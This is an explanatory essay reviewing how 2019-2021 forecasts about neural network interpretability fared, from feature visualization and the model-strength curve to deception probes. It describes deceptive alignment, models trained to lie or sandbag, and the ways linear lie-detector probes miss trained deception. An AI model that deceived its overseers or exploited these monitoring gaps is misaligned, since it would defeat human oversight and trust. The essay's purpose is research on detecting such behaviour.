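# Forecasts of interpretability made between 2019 and 2021 and how they fared

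## What inspection of neural networks was expected to do in 2019

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network computes internally. Researchers look at the numbers between a network's input and output and try to work out what they represent, whereas someone testing the network gives it inputs and grades the outputs. Many writers in 2019 called interpretability work transparency.

By 2019, inspecting neural networks had become a serious interest of people worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a human can. They hoped engineers would one day be able to see what a trained system had learned and use that to decide whether to release it. Between 2019 and 2021, several of them wrote down how much they expected inspection to reveal, and some designed safety proposals that depended on it revealing a great deal.

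### Neurons, weights and feature visualization

A neural network is a long calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. In an image classifier the input is the colour values of the pixels, and the output is a score for each category the network knows, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". The calculation runs through a series of layers, each made of many small units called neurons. A neuron takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a factor called a weight, adds up the results along with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function *f*, often one that turns negative numbers into zero:

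$$a = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The result, *a*, is the neuron's activation for that image. Training adjusts the weights gradually until the scores are right. Nobody picks the weights by hand, so an engineer can print every number in the finished network and still not know what any of them is for.

Much of the early work used GoogLeNet, a Google image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. According to Google Research's blog post *Feature Visualization* (2017), GoogLeNet's early layers respond to edges, and later ones to textures, then patterns, then parts of objects. The longer article it announced, also called *Feature Visualization* (2017), explains how to find out what a single neuron responds to. The researcher keeps the network's weights fixed and changes the image. Starting from random noise, a program calculates how a small change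 to each pixel would affect the neuron's activation, adjusts every pixel in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) points out that neuroscientists have long done something similar with living cells, looking for the stimulus that makes a given cell fire most.

Optimising an image only to excite a neuron produces visual static that excites the neuron but looks like nothing recognisable. Researchers therefore add constraints, such as shifting, rotating or rescaling the image slightly between steps, or penalising very fine detail. Stronger constraints give more lifelike pictures but make it less clear how much of the picture came from the network and how much from the constraint.

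Unit 143 in GoogLeNet's mixed4a layer appears to respond to fur texture, although the basic procedure generates an image that could reasonably suggest a dog head detector, with eyes and downward-curving edges like the tops of dogs' heads. The researchers then generated several images at once, with a bonus for differing from one another. Some of the new images had no eyes and one had edges curving upward, but all of them showed fur. Photographs from the dataset broadly confirmed that the unit responds to fur texture, and they included a spoon whose texture and colour were close enough to dog fur to activate it.

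The first picture misled because a neuron has some activation for every possible image, and the procedure finds only one local maximum. *Transparency and AGI safety*, an essay from January 2021, adds that a human chooses the label and has no known correct answer to check it against. Some neurons don't fit any single label. Unit 55 in the layer mixed4e, for example, responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. Researchers later explained such neurons by superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons.

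### Why good test results were not enough

Fur detectors matter to AI safety because of inner alignment, a problem that Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk, Vladimir Mikulik and colleagues described in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Training selects a network that scores well on some objective. If that network is itself an optimizer, a system that searches for ways to achieve a goal, its goal may differ from the objective it was trained on. Inner alignment is the problem of making the two match.

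The worst case is deceptive alignment, in which the model has a different goal and has learned enough about its situation to predict that training will change it if it scores poorly. Behaving well is then the best way to protect its goal, at least until training ends.

Suppose a developer has two models, one with the intended goal and one deceptively aligned. Both give the same good answers on every test, since the deceptive one behaves well whenever it expects a test, so the developer can't distinguish them by any score calculated from those answers. But if the two have the same architecture and would act differently after release, their weights must differ, and a person able to read the weights would have a difference to find.

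In *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an August 2019 interview by AI Impacts, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano worried that overseers might be unable to tell a system doing the right thing from one doing the wrong thing, even if they knew what the right thing was. He was still fairly hopeful about inner alignment, and counted on interpretability, adversarial training and verification. In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it on them. Verification means proving that a model meets some specification.

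*Transparency and AGI safety* argues for relying heavily on interpretability because nobody can guarantee in advance that adversarial training will catch every failure. Verification needs a description of all the inputs a system might meet, which looks hopeless for a system deployed in the world. The author admitted that this was not a proof, only "a failure of my imagination otherwise", and as a sanity check went through Hubinger's 2020 review of eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI. For inner alignment, every proposal seemed to need either good interpretability or a model that disregards distant consequences.

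Inspecting a network has its own limits, even in principle. In the essay's hypothetical example, an inspector finds that an AI meant to run a paperclip factory has been learning about biological weapons, and so keeps it out of the factory. A commenter objected that a model might contain no such knowledge when inspected and still assemble a dangerous plan later from pieces that each look harmless. The same commenter doubted that inspection would help much until alignment researchers had worked out what to look for. I find the second objection hard to dismiss, because even a perfect list of a network's features would not show which ones are dangerous.

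### The documents of 2019

Chris Olah's work inspired most of these hopes. He led the Clarity team at OpenAI and had earlier worked on feature visualization at Google Brain. Olah had written little about what the work might do for AGI safety, so Hubinger published a post called *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* on 1 November 2019. Filan (2021) introduced Hubinger on the podcast AXRP as a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and a former OpenAI intern.

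Hubinger wrote the document after long exchanges with Olah and warned at the top that it was "my interpretation of what Chris believes". Olah replied in the comments that it was "a pretty accurate description of my present views", and gave colleagues much of the credit for the ideas. His endorsement is enough to treat the main claims as his, though the exact wording is Hubinger's.

Hubinger listed four uses for interpretability, in Olah's order of importance:

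1. Auditing. Developers inspect a model before release, and if it has learned something dangerous they throw it away and train another. The Clarity team was already practising on models with planted faults, in what it called the auditing game.
2. Deliberate design. Engineers who understand why a network works can stop relying on trial and error. Olah also expected a change of attitude: people who have only ever seen bridges made by piling up wood do not notice that nobody has analysed the structure.
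3. Feedback on process. Trainers reward a model for how it reached an answer as well as for the answer. Olah and his co-authors had already seen the danger, which is that a model may learn to look good to the inspector.
4. Microscope AI. Developers train a network to predict, never let it act, and extract what it has learned for humans to use. Olah doubted that such systems could compete with ones that act, and was mostly betting on the other three.

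Hubinger limited the hope for auditing to cases where the AI is not actively trying to deceive the tools. The main promise therefore did not cover deceptive alignment, the case in which safety researchers most needed to look inside a network.

All four uses depend on Olah's belief that very strong interpretability is possible. Hubinger compared it to turning a compiled program back into readable code. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a large operating system, but it would be faithful to the network and a human could understand it. Olah also drew a curve on which models become easier to read as they approach human ability. When a commenter asked what "faithful" meant, Gabriel Goh of the Clarity team gave a working definition of an interpretable network that could replace the original with no loss of final accuracy, and added that the team had no interest in approximations.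 This standard is demanding but useful, because someone can check whether a replacement network meets it.

The other main source is a set of interviews by AI Impacts, a research group. In *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* (2020), Asya Bergal explained that the group had sought out researchers who were relatively optimistic about AI safety: Ernest Davis, Christiano, Rohin Shah, Adam Gleave and Robin Hanson. The interviews are therefore a poor guide to what the whole field expected. MIRI's researchers, for instance, were much more pessimistic than Christiano about inner alignment. Bergal also noticed that many of the arguments were not very technical and relied on general views about how research progresses and how institutions respond to problems.

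### Scoring a forecast without a date

A forecast is easy to score when it has a deadline and a probability. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, scored forecasts on 69 questions from Metaculus, a website that collects numerical forecasts. Forecasters there spread their probability over a range of possible values, and their score depends on how much of it they put near the correct value.

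The 2019 documents contain almost no forecasts about interpretability with probabilities or dates. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, Shah, then a PhD student at Berkeley, put the chance of AGI within two decades at about 50%, and the chance that humanity would avoid extinction by misaligned AI without extra effort from safety-minded people at about 90%. But he gave no figure for his belief that AI systems would become more interpretable as they grew more powerful. Bergal (2019), in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, singled out this belief as unusual. Christiano gave numbers for alignment risk but called them "very made up". The nearest thing to a date in Hubinger's post is Olah's expectation that impressive results should be fairly easy to get "over the next few years".

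Vague forecasts can still be wrong. It helps to pull apart three sorts of claim that the writers tended to run together.

Some claims are about networks, for example that they learn meaningful features or that stronger networks learn clearer concepts. These claims need no deadline, because researchers can test them by examining current networks, which are far stronger than any available in 2019.

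Claims about tools, such as the claim that an audit will reliably catch a dangerous flaw, need to be tested on cases where someone already knows the right answer. Failure so far proves less about these claims, because better tools may come later. A claim about networks can also be true while the matching claim about tools is false. Daniel Filan made this point in a review of Hubinger's post about a year after it appeared. He noted that humans have concepts that other humans understand easily, yet neuroscientists still struggle to recover them from the wiring of the brain.

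Claims about timing can become false as time passes, and even when nobody named a year, a tool's purpose often implies a deadline. For example, a method for checking systems before release is late if developers release the systems first. Filan hoped to know "in five or so years" whether Olah's plan to reorient machine learning around understanding models had worked, so 2026 is a fair time to check.

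Each forecast receives one of four verdicts. A forecast is borne out if the evidence supports it as the forecaster stated it, on the kind of model the forecaster had in mind. It is partly borne out if only a weaker or narrower version holds. It is not borne out if a fair test went against it, or if the tool was not ready by the time it had to be. It is not yet testable if its conditions have never arisen. For example, Olah thought that a developer with a long lead might stick to microscope AI for a while, but this is not yet testable because the leading developers went on to build agents.

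### Counting papers

In February 2021 Metaculus opened a question titled *How many e-prints on AI Safety, interpretability or explainability will be published*, covering papers posted to arXiv, the main archive for the field, between 14 February 2021 and 14 February 2031. The median forecast from 49 participants was about 14,400, and the middle half of the distribution ran from about 8,400 to 23,400. The question stayed open until April 2025, so these figures may include revisions made after 2021.

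The ten-year forecast of 14,400 papers by 2031 cannot be tested yet. The best count so far comes from a two-year version of the question with the same starting date, which resolved at 1,211 papers against a median forecast of 1,464. Forecasters were also slightly high on a one-year version, with a median of 583 against 560 papers, and on a six-month version, with 287 against 260. To reach 14,400, the remaining eight years would have to average about 1,650 papers each, some 2.7 times the rate of the first two, which is plausible for a growing field. A version covering 2021 through 2026, with a median forecast of 7,121, is due to resolve on 31 December 2026 and should give a firmer answer.

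Even a perfect count of papers would be weak evidence of whether anyone can read a neural network. The total includes the rest of AI safety as well as interpretability, and it counts papers showing that a method fails the same as papers showing that one works. A field can also publish many papers because its central problem remains unsolved. Prieto suspected that over short periods the tournament's paper counts might follow the conference calendar more than real growth. Across the tournament, forecasters expected too many papers and too little progress on benchmarks, so the number of papers was a poor proxy even for how fast AI was improving.

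## The forecast that stronger models would be easier to read

In 2019 Olah and Shah both forecast that neural networks would become easier to understand as they improved, at least until they reached roughly human ability. It seems natural to expect the opposite, because larger networks have more neurons and weights. If they were right, most other plans for interpretability would become more practical over time.

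### Olah's curve

Olah explained his view with a graph of interpretability against model strength. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes the line as going down, then up, then down again.

Interpretability starts high because very simple models are easy to read. Linear regression, for instance, multiplies each input by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. If a model of house prices has a coefficient of 2,000 for floor area in square metres, each extra square metre adds 2,000 to the predicted price.

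The line falls once models are complex enough to form their own concepts. Olah attributed this to a lack of capacity. A weak network can't represent the concepts its task needs, so it relies on confused ones that only roughly match them. For example, a network without room for a proper dog detector might use some mixture of fur, grass and collars.

Olah found that InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, was more interpretable than AlexNet, an earlier and less accurate image classifier. He expected interpretability to keep increasing as networks got stronger, until they performed at about human level, reasoning that stronger networks have room for the right concepts.

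Past that point, he thought, networks would still have crisp concepts, but these would be increasingly alien, and the networks would become harder to interpret again. Hubinger concluded that interpretability should stay useful up to AGI, though perhaps not far beyond it. He also suspected that this last decline assumes the human interpreter is working unaided. With an "amplified overseer", a person assisted by AI, interpretability might level off or even keep rising.

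AlexNet and GoogLeNet are weak evidence for a curve that covers such a wide range of models. They differ in design as well as strength, and both could only classify images.

Olah repeated the forecast in 2021, in an interview with Rob Wiblin titled *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. By then he had two versions of the capacity explanation. A network that is too small may use one neuron for several unrelated purposes, or it may lack the computing power to build the right abstraction at all. He said only that features "often" become crisper as networks grow, and that the point at which they become alien is an empirical question.

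### Shah's reason

Shah had made a similar forecast in his interview with AI Impacts on 6 August 2019, nearly three months before Hubinger's post. He used Olah's work to illustrate the idea but gave a different reason for it, the breadth of a system's training.

A system that only has to handle a narrow task can make predictions using features that people ignore because they are useless for anything else. Shah joked about late neurons in image classifiers that look like detectors for "lemon tennis balls". A system that has to handle a wide range of situations should end up with features closer to the ones people use, such as objects, causes and three-dimensional space.

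Robert Long, one of the interviewers, asked why AI systems wouldn't go past human features to better ones. "I think they would eventually," Shah answered, but he expected them to use human features first. He admitted that some of this was raw intuition. Like Olah, he forecast a human-like stage followed by a departure from it.

Another interviewer, Sara Haxhia, didn't see how human-like concepts would make a neural network more readable. Shah agreed that the raw activations would remain meaningless to a person looking directly at them. He meant that techniques like feature visualization would get easier, so that a researcher might one day find something such as a neuron that detects deception. He gave no probability for any of this and called it "a lot sketchier" than his previous reason for optimism.

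If Olah was right about capacity, a bigger network should be easier to interpret even when trained on the same data, whereas if Shah was right about breadth, more varied data should make a network easier to interpret even when its size stays the same.

### The diversity hypothesis

Jacob Hilton, Nick Cammarata and colleagues tested something close to Shah's explanation in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020). Olah, who had guided the project, told Wiblin that it was "maybe the most rigorous result" suggesting that better models are more interpretable.

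The researchers trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and saws to reach a coin. A program generates each level at random, so the network can't succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. The researchers found features that detected coins, saws and enemies in the third of the network's five convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns. To check the saw feature, they edited the weights to remove it. The share of levels lost to saws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other kinds of failure hardly changed.

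The other layers were much harder to interpret. CoinRun varies the layout of objects but has only a handful of visual patterns and a few simple rules. The network's early layers seemed mostly to have memorised combinations of colours, and its late layers mixed objects together in ways that were hard to decipher. The only readable layer was the one that dealt with objects, whose layout was the one thing the game varied.

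This pattern suggested the diversity hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a network usually develops readable features for objects when the objects in its training data vary enough, and usually doesn't otherwise, and the same goes for simpler visual patterns and for more abstract concepts. The researchers expected only general features to make sense to people. Without enough variety in the data, a network can score well by memorising, so training does not favour general features. Diversity alone is not always enough, because a feature also has to be relevant to the task.

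To test the hypothesis, they trained networks on between 100 and 100,000 levels, with two networks for each number of levels. Two researchers then rated eight features in each network on whether the feature kept to the same kind of object and whether its effect on the network's estimate of success made sense. For each number of levels, the table averages the four sets of ratings and the two networks' results on unseen levels.

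| Training levels | Features rated interpretable | Unseen levels completed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 63% |
| 300 | 13% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 14% | 74% |
| 3,000 | 35% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 68% | 97% |
| 30,000 | 85% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 84% | 99% |

Nearly all the improvement in readability came between 1,000 and 30,000 levels. Below that range, networks got better at the game but no easier to read.

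The ratings were noisy. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other rated 8.75%. Nobody told the raters how many levels a network had trained on, but they could partly guess it from the graphs, and they stopped rating once the trend looked clear. The researchers described the results as "primarily illustrative" and the hypothesis as "highly unproven". They also tried to make the game more visually diverse by generating its artwork at random, but feature visualization still produced only featureless clouds of colour.

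This experiment supports Shah more than Olah, since it varied the training data and kept the network's capacity the same. Olah's second example also fits Shah's reasoning. CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with captions, has a neuron that responds to the colour yellow and to the written words "yellow", "lemon" and "banana". Another responds to anxious faces, the names of psychiatric medicines and other signs of mental illness. People use these concepts, although Olah said he would never have guessed that about 5% of CLIP's last layer would deal with geography.

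### Tests on human participants

To find out whether a typical neuron has become clearer, researchers have to sample neurons at random and test people on them, rather than rely on striking examples. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) did this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They began with a hypothesis much like Olah's, that a larger network can give more of its features their own neurons, making each neuron less ambiguous.

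They compared nine image networks, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Most were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs, but two CLIP networks were trained on 400 million images, so the comparison could test Shah's explanation as well as Olah's.

The researchers picked 84 neurons or similar units at random from each network. For each unit, a participant saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. The participant then predicted which of two new images would activate it more. Someone guessing would be right half the time. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed every quality check.

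When the examples were photographs, participants were right about 80% of the time for every network. The networks' accuracy at classifying images ranged from about 60% to 85%, but the more accurate ones were no easier to read. None was easier to read than GoogLeNet, the oldest of the nine, and the newest designs were slightly harder. When the examples were synthetic images from feature visualization, the more accurate networks seemed to be harder to read. This counts against Shah's forecast in particular, because he had named feature visualization as a technique that would get easier.

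Training on 400 million images made no clear difference to how readable the CLIP networks were overall. It may have made their later layers more readable and their early layers less so, which would fit Olah's description of CLIP's abstract late neurons.

Even the 80% overstates how well people understood the units, because the two test images were the most and least activating in the whole dataset. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with slightly less extreme images on two networks. Scores dropped sharply when the examples were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthetic images.

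Three years later, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the test. They replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about a unit. Scores should have dropped to 50%, but participants scored 60.0% for ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a newer design called a vision transformer. The remaining examples showed what the unit ignored, so participants could often find the answer by elimination.

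The flaw favoured some networks over others. In the 2023 results, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%, but ResNet-50 was about 23 points above its own baseline and ViT-B/32 was about 27 points above its own. The 2023 study is therefore weak evidence that newer networks are harder to read. It still doesn't show the steady improvement that Olah and Shah expected.

Olah's original observation may well be correct, since the 2023 comparison started with GoogLeNet and left out AlexNet. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) used automatic measures of interpretability, checked against human judgements, and found that smaller and less accurate convolutional networks usually scored lower, as did vision transformers. Readability may have improved among early convolutional networks and then stopped improving as the designs changed.

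### GPT-4 and the neurons of GPT-2

Language models are a better test of these ambitious forecasts than image classifiers are, because they train on far more varied material. They also have too many neurons for people to study one by one. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, therefore had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, explain all 307,200 neurons in the much older GPT-2.

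The method has three steps. In the first, as *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes it, the explaining model receives passages of text along with the neuron's activation at each word or word fragment, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to. Next, a model uses only that description to predict the neuron's activations on text. Finally, a program scores the description by how closely the predictions match the real activations.

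Most descriptions scored badly. Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, had a description that scored at least 0.8, and most of those neurons were not very interesting. The researchers also varied the size of the model they were explaining. Contrary to the forecasts, the technique "works poorly for larger models", possibly because later layers are harder to explain, according to OpenAI's announcement.

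A low score, though, may mean either that the neuron has no simple meaning or that GPT-4 failed to find one. GPT-4's explanations were worse than those of humans, and scores rose when a more capable model did the explaining, so part of the apparent decline in scores with model size could come from the explainer. High scores are not very reliable either. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found that even the most confident explanations had high error rates, and that the neurons had little or no causal effect on how the model handled the concepts named in the explanations.

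More recent evidence is more favorable to the forecast. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 finding by Dravid and colleagues that certain recurring populations of neurons become more selective as the model grows, with each neuron coming closer to having a single meaning. Olah's capacity explanation predicts this. However, the finding covers only the neurons that recur, and a model can gain clearer neurons of this kind while most of its others remain hard to interpret.

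### Whether single neurons are the wrong unit

A defender of the forecasts could reply that all these tests examined individual units, while Olah and Shah were making claims about concepts, and a network may store a clear concept across many neurons. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that superposition makes it more plausible that a feature in a language model is a pattern across many neurons than the activity of one. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledged that their test assumed one feature per unit.

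They also found some support for the objection. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, David Klindt and Brendel replaced the human participants with an automatic measure of image similarity. According to Colin and colleagues, most of the differences between networks came from a minority of very unreadable units, which the researchers linked to superposition. Ranking networks by how readable their neurons are may therefore partly rank them by how much superposition they use.

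The reply is less convincing as a defence of what Olah and Shah said in 2019. Olah planned to understand a network by inspecting every neuron if necessary, and Shah explained his forecast by describing a search for the image that most excites a particular neuron. Testing neurons was therefore a fair way to test their forecasts as stated. The underlying idea might still hold for a better unit than the neuron.

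Colin and colleagues provide the most direct test. They compared six vision transformers using sparse autoencoders, small networks that express a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Two of the transformers were supervised classifiers, trained on labelled images. The other four, CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3, were foundation models, which are trained on broader data and serve many purposes.

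Participants studied examples of a feature and then did one of two tasks. Some clicked on the part of a new image where they thought the feature would be active. Others described the feature in their own words, and the researchers measured how well the descriptions matched the images and each other. Participants could not do either task by eliminating a wrong option. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

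On the clicking task, where chance is 50, the larger supervised classifier scored 86 and the smaller one 80.3. CLIP scored 79.7, DINOv3 79.6, SigLIP 71.4 and DINOv2 71. The descriptions gave a similar ranking. Every foundation model was harder to read than the supervised classifier of the same size, although the foundation models classified images better. Six networks are too few to rule out a modest relationship between ability and readability, but the correlations between readability and classification accuracy were all negative.

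The two supervised classifiers are the only pair that differ mainly in size, and their results slightly support Olah. People found the larger classifier's features easier to locate and agreed more about what those features were, but their descriptions matched the images no better. This advantage disappeared in the comparison with foundation models. Broad training did not help either, though Shah's argument would suggest that it should.

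Nobody has yet run a comparable human test on language models of several sizes. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used sparse autoencoders to extract interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model from Anthropic. It showed that a large model can contain readable features, but not that they are clearer than those in a small model.

*SAIF* (2025), which looked for features involved in following instructions, comes closer to a comparison. In Gemma-2-2b, a model with about two billion parameters, a dictionary of about 16,000 features found almost nothing interpretable, but a dictionary of 65,000 worked well. In two models of eight and nine billion parameters, even the smallest dictionaries worked well. These results do not confirm the forecast, because the small model also had readable features, which the smaller dictionary missed.

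The same problem affects any comparison that depends on a tool. Larger dictionaries recover more and finer features from the same model, so researchers may mistake a better dictionary for a more interpretable model. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) cites a warning by Bereska and Gavves (2024) that the trend might run the other way, with extracted features becoming less interpretable as models get bigger and more complex.

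### The rising part of the curve

The forecast that models would keep getting easier to read until they reached human level has not held up. Olah based it on image networks, but two studies of such networks, with different units and tasks, found that stronger ones were no easier for people to read. Changing the unit from neurons to dictionary features did not reveal the trend either. The part of the forecast about weak models looks sounder, since poor or narrowly trained networks do seem to have less clear features, but Olah had already seen that when he made the forecast.

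The evidence is less clear for language models. The 2023 result suggests that stronger models are harder to read, while the 2026 result on recurring neurons suggests the opposite, and both have limits. If a fair comparison across model sizes confirmed the newer result for features in general, the verdict should change to "partly borne out".

Shah's premise that capable systems come to use broadly human features has been partly borne out, and it did better than his conclusion. CLIP's neurons are good examples, and the SemanticLens paper found that newer and better versions of CLIP agree more closely with human perception. *Brain Decodes Deep Nets* (2024) compared the layers of vision models with the visual areas of the human brain, which process images in a hierarchy of stages. Larger versions of many models matched that hierarchy less well, while larger versions of CLIP matched it better.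 The task a network learns seems to matter more than its size.

Human-like features should still make networks easier to read. Colin and colleagues found that networks that grouped things into the same broad categories as people had more readable features, with a correlation of 0.84 on the clicking task. Shah was probably right that human-like features and readability go together, but wrong to expect that more powerful systems would reliably have both.

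### The alien part

Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may owe some of their ability to "superhuman" features, which work well but make little sense to people. This sounds like the final stretch of Olah's curve, except that Olah predicted alien but crisp features, and the hard-to-read features in this study tended to be diffuse, spreading over large areas of the image. People did better with networks whose features were confined to smaller regions, with a correlation of 0.91 on the clicking task.

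DINOv3 also fits poorly with the superhuman explanation. It was among the most capable of the six networks, yet it scored almost nine points higher than its predecessor, DINOv2, on the clicking task. Its training explicitly encourages local features. If high ability required alien concepts, a better network should not have become easier to read after a change in its training objective.

The alien part of the curve cannot be tested yet. Models already outperform people at many tasks. For example, Olah said in 2021 that image classifiers were better than he was at telling dog breeds apart. But there is not yet a way to measure crispness separately from human understanding. When a participant fails to understand a feature, the feature may be a precise concept that humans lack or it may be a muddle, and these experiments give the same low score in either case. People can also be confident about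 features they have misunderstood. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, which came last on the clicking task.

Olah thought people might still be able to understand alien concepts. He quoted the designer Bret Victor, who observed that people can't hear ultrasound but can see it on an oscilloscope, and he hoped interpretability tools would similarly make unfamiliar thoughts understandable. This suggests a possible test of whether a feature is crisp. If people can't make sense of the feature at first but learn to predict it accurately after practising with a good tool, it must have been crisp from the start.

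## The forecast that a deception detector would be found inside models

In August 2019, Shah told AI Impacts that stronger networks would be easier to interpret, and he illustrated the idea with an imaginary neuron. Researchers would look for the input that activates the neuron most and might find a dialogue between two people. The neuron would detect whether person A was trying to deceive person B. Shah called this "a straw version" of his view, close to the right intuition but not exactly what he meant.

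He expected models to contain something like a deception detector because deception is a useful concept for modelling the world, along with agency, wanting and manipulation. He cared about deception in particular because he thought that if misaligned AI ever caused human extinction, it would almost certainly have deceived people along the way.

A deception detector inside a network could track either of two things. It could track deception in the material the network processes, such as which character in a crime novel is lying, or it could track whether the network itself is lying to its user. Shah described only the first kind, but someone overseeing a powerful AI mostly needs the second, and many researchers hoped interpretability would provide it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, cites Olah, Hubinger,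 Christiano and Shah among those who named catching an AI's own lies as a key use of interpretability.

### Deception as a topic

In 2024, Anthropic found features of the crime-novel kind. *Scaling Monosemanticity* used sparse autoencoders to break down the activity in the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Some of these features related to lying, deception and power-seeking, including "treacherous turns", in which an AI behaves well until it is powerful enough to stop doing so. Each feature was a direction across many neurons rather than the single neuron Shah had talked about finding, but he had told his interviewers that he didn't mean only that technique.

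Many of the features responded to both an idea and its instances. The researchers gave the example of a feature that responded both to code with security flaws and to abstract discussion of such flaws. This is an impressive sign of understanding, but a deception feature of this kind would respond to an essay about lying as well as to a lie.

The researchers could also change the strength of a feature and see related changes in the model's behaviour, which showed that features play a causal role. This is not enough for a deception detector, because even if amplifying a feature makes a model deceptive, the model may have other ways to deceive that leave the feature inactive.

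The researchers warned against reading too much into the existence of these features, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. Shah's example has held up as a forecast that capable models would represent deception. This was a fairly safe forecast for language models, since a system can hardly learn to predict human writing well without keeping track of who is lying to whom.

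### How a deception probe works

To test whether a model's activity reveals its own lies, researchers usually train a probe, a simple classifier that reads one property from that activity. At each token (a word or word fragment), a layer of the model produces a list of numbers, *h*. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of these numbers plus a constant, as a neuron does, and converts the total into a probability of deception:

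$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training adjusts only the probe's weights *w* and constant *b*. The model itself stays the same.

The best-known method comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025) by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues describe it in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026). Goldowsky-Dill's team starts with simple statements, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth". They feed each statement to the model twice as if the model had written it, once after telling it to pretend to be honest and once after telling it to pretend to be deceptive. They then record the activity at one layer for every token except the last five.

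Because the statement is cut off at "The blue whale is the...", it is not yet true or false, and its words are the same in both versions. Only the instruction can make the activity differ, so the probe has to learn the difference between a model told to be honest and one told to deceive.

The tests use responses the model wrote itself, in situations unlike the training data. In one, the model plays a trading bot that receives an insider tip. If it trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information, and it can confess or lie. The researchers average the probe's scores over each response and flag it if the average exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold so that the probe flags only 1% of ordinary, harmless responses. The detection rate is the share of deceptive responses that the probe flags.

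Many papers also report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. It needs no threshold, and it is 1 for a perfect probe and 0.5 for guessing.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported AUROCs above 0.96 on tests such as insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on an evaluation), and detection rates of at least 96% with 1% false alarms. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce that performance only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens, although the probe judged each response by its average token score. Correcting the threshold reduced the detection rate on a set of role-playing scenarios from 96% to 73.2%. The probe still ranked responses as well as before,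 but a monitor needs a threshold, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had already noted that the choice of threshold was unstable.

### Other models and other lies

Natarajan and colleagues tried the recipe on Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small Google model, with ten sets of deceptive and honest responses. The average AUROC was only 0.689. The probe scored 0.984 on a game whose instructions told the model to lie, but 0.374 on a test that pressured the model to contradict facts it knew. A score below 0.5 is worse than guessing, because the probe tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

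The information was present in the activity. When the researchers trained a separate probe on examples from each dataset, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Some of this performance may come from accidental differences between the honest and dishonest examples within a dataset. Still, it suggests that different lies produce different patterns of activity, and the researchers advised companies to build probes for the specific kinds of deception they worry about.

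A probe that detects one kind of deception can miss another, which is a problem for anyone worried about deception that nobody has seen yet. The probe in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) separated truthful responses almost perfectly from deceptive ones written on instruction, but it could barely identify deception that the model produced without being told to.

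Cooney and colleagues made 13 models that had learned to lie through training, using two versions of Qwen, an open model from China. One kind assumes the user is a woman and chooses feminine word endings when translating the user's sentences into French, yet denies knowing the user's gender. The model's written reasoning mentions the user's gender and the need to deny knowing it, which is good evidence that the denial is a lie.

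The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest answers it lets through. Guessing gives 0.5. For the Goldowsky-Dill recipe, the median was 0.85 on instructed lies but 0.52 on the trained liars. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so its scores still partly separated lies from honest answers even though the threshold had become almost useless. A new probe, which used the model's activity as it answered the question "did you lie?", reached a balanced accuracy of 0.65.

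Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, lies that the models were instructed to tell were easier to detect in more capable models. This fits Shah's expectation that stronger systems would be easier to read, though the researchers did not test whether the pattern also holds for lies that come from training.

### What a probe may be tracking instead

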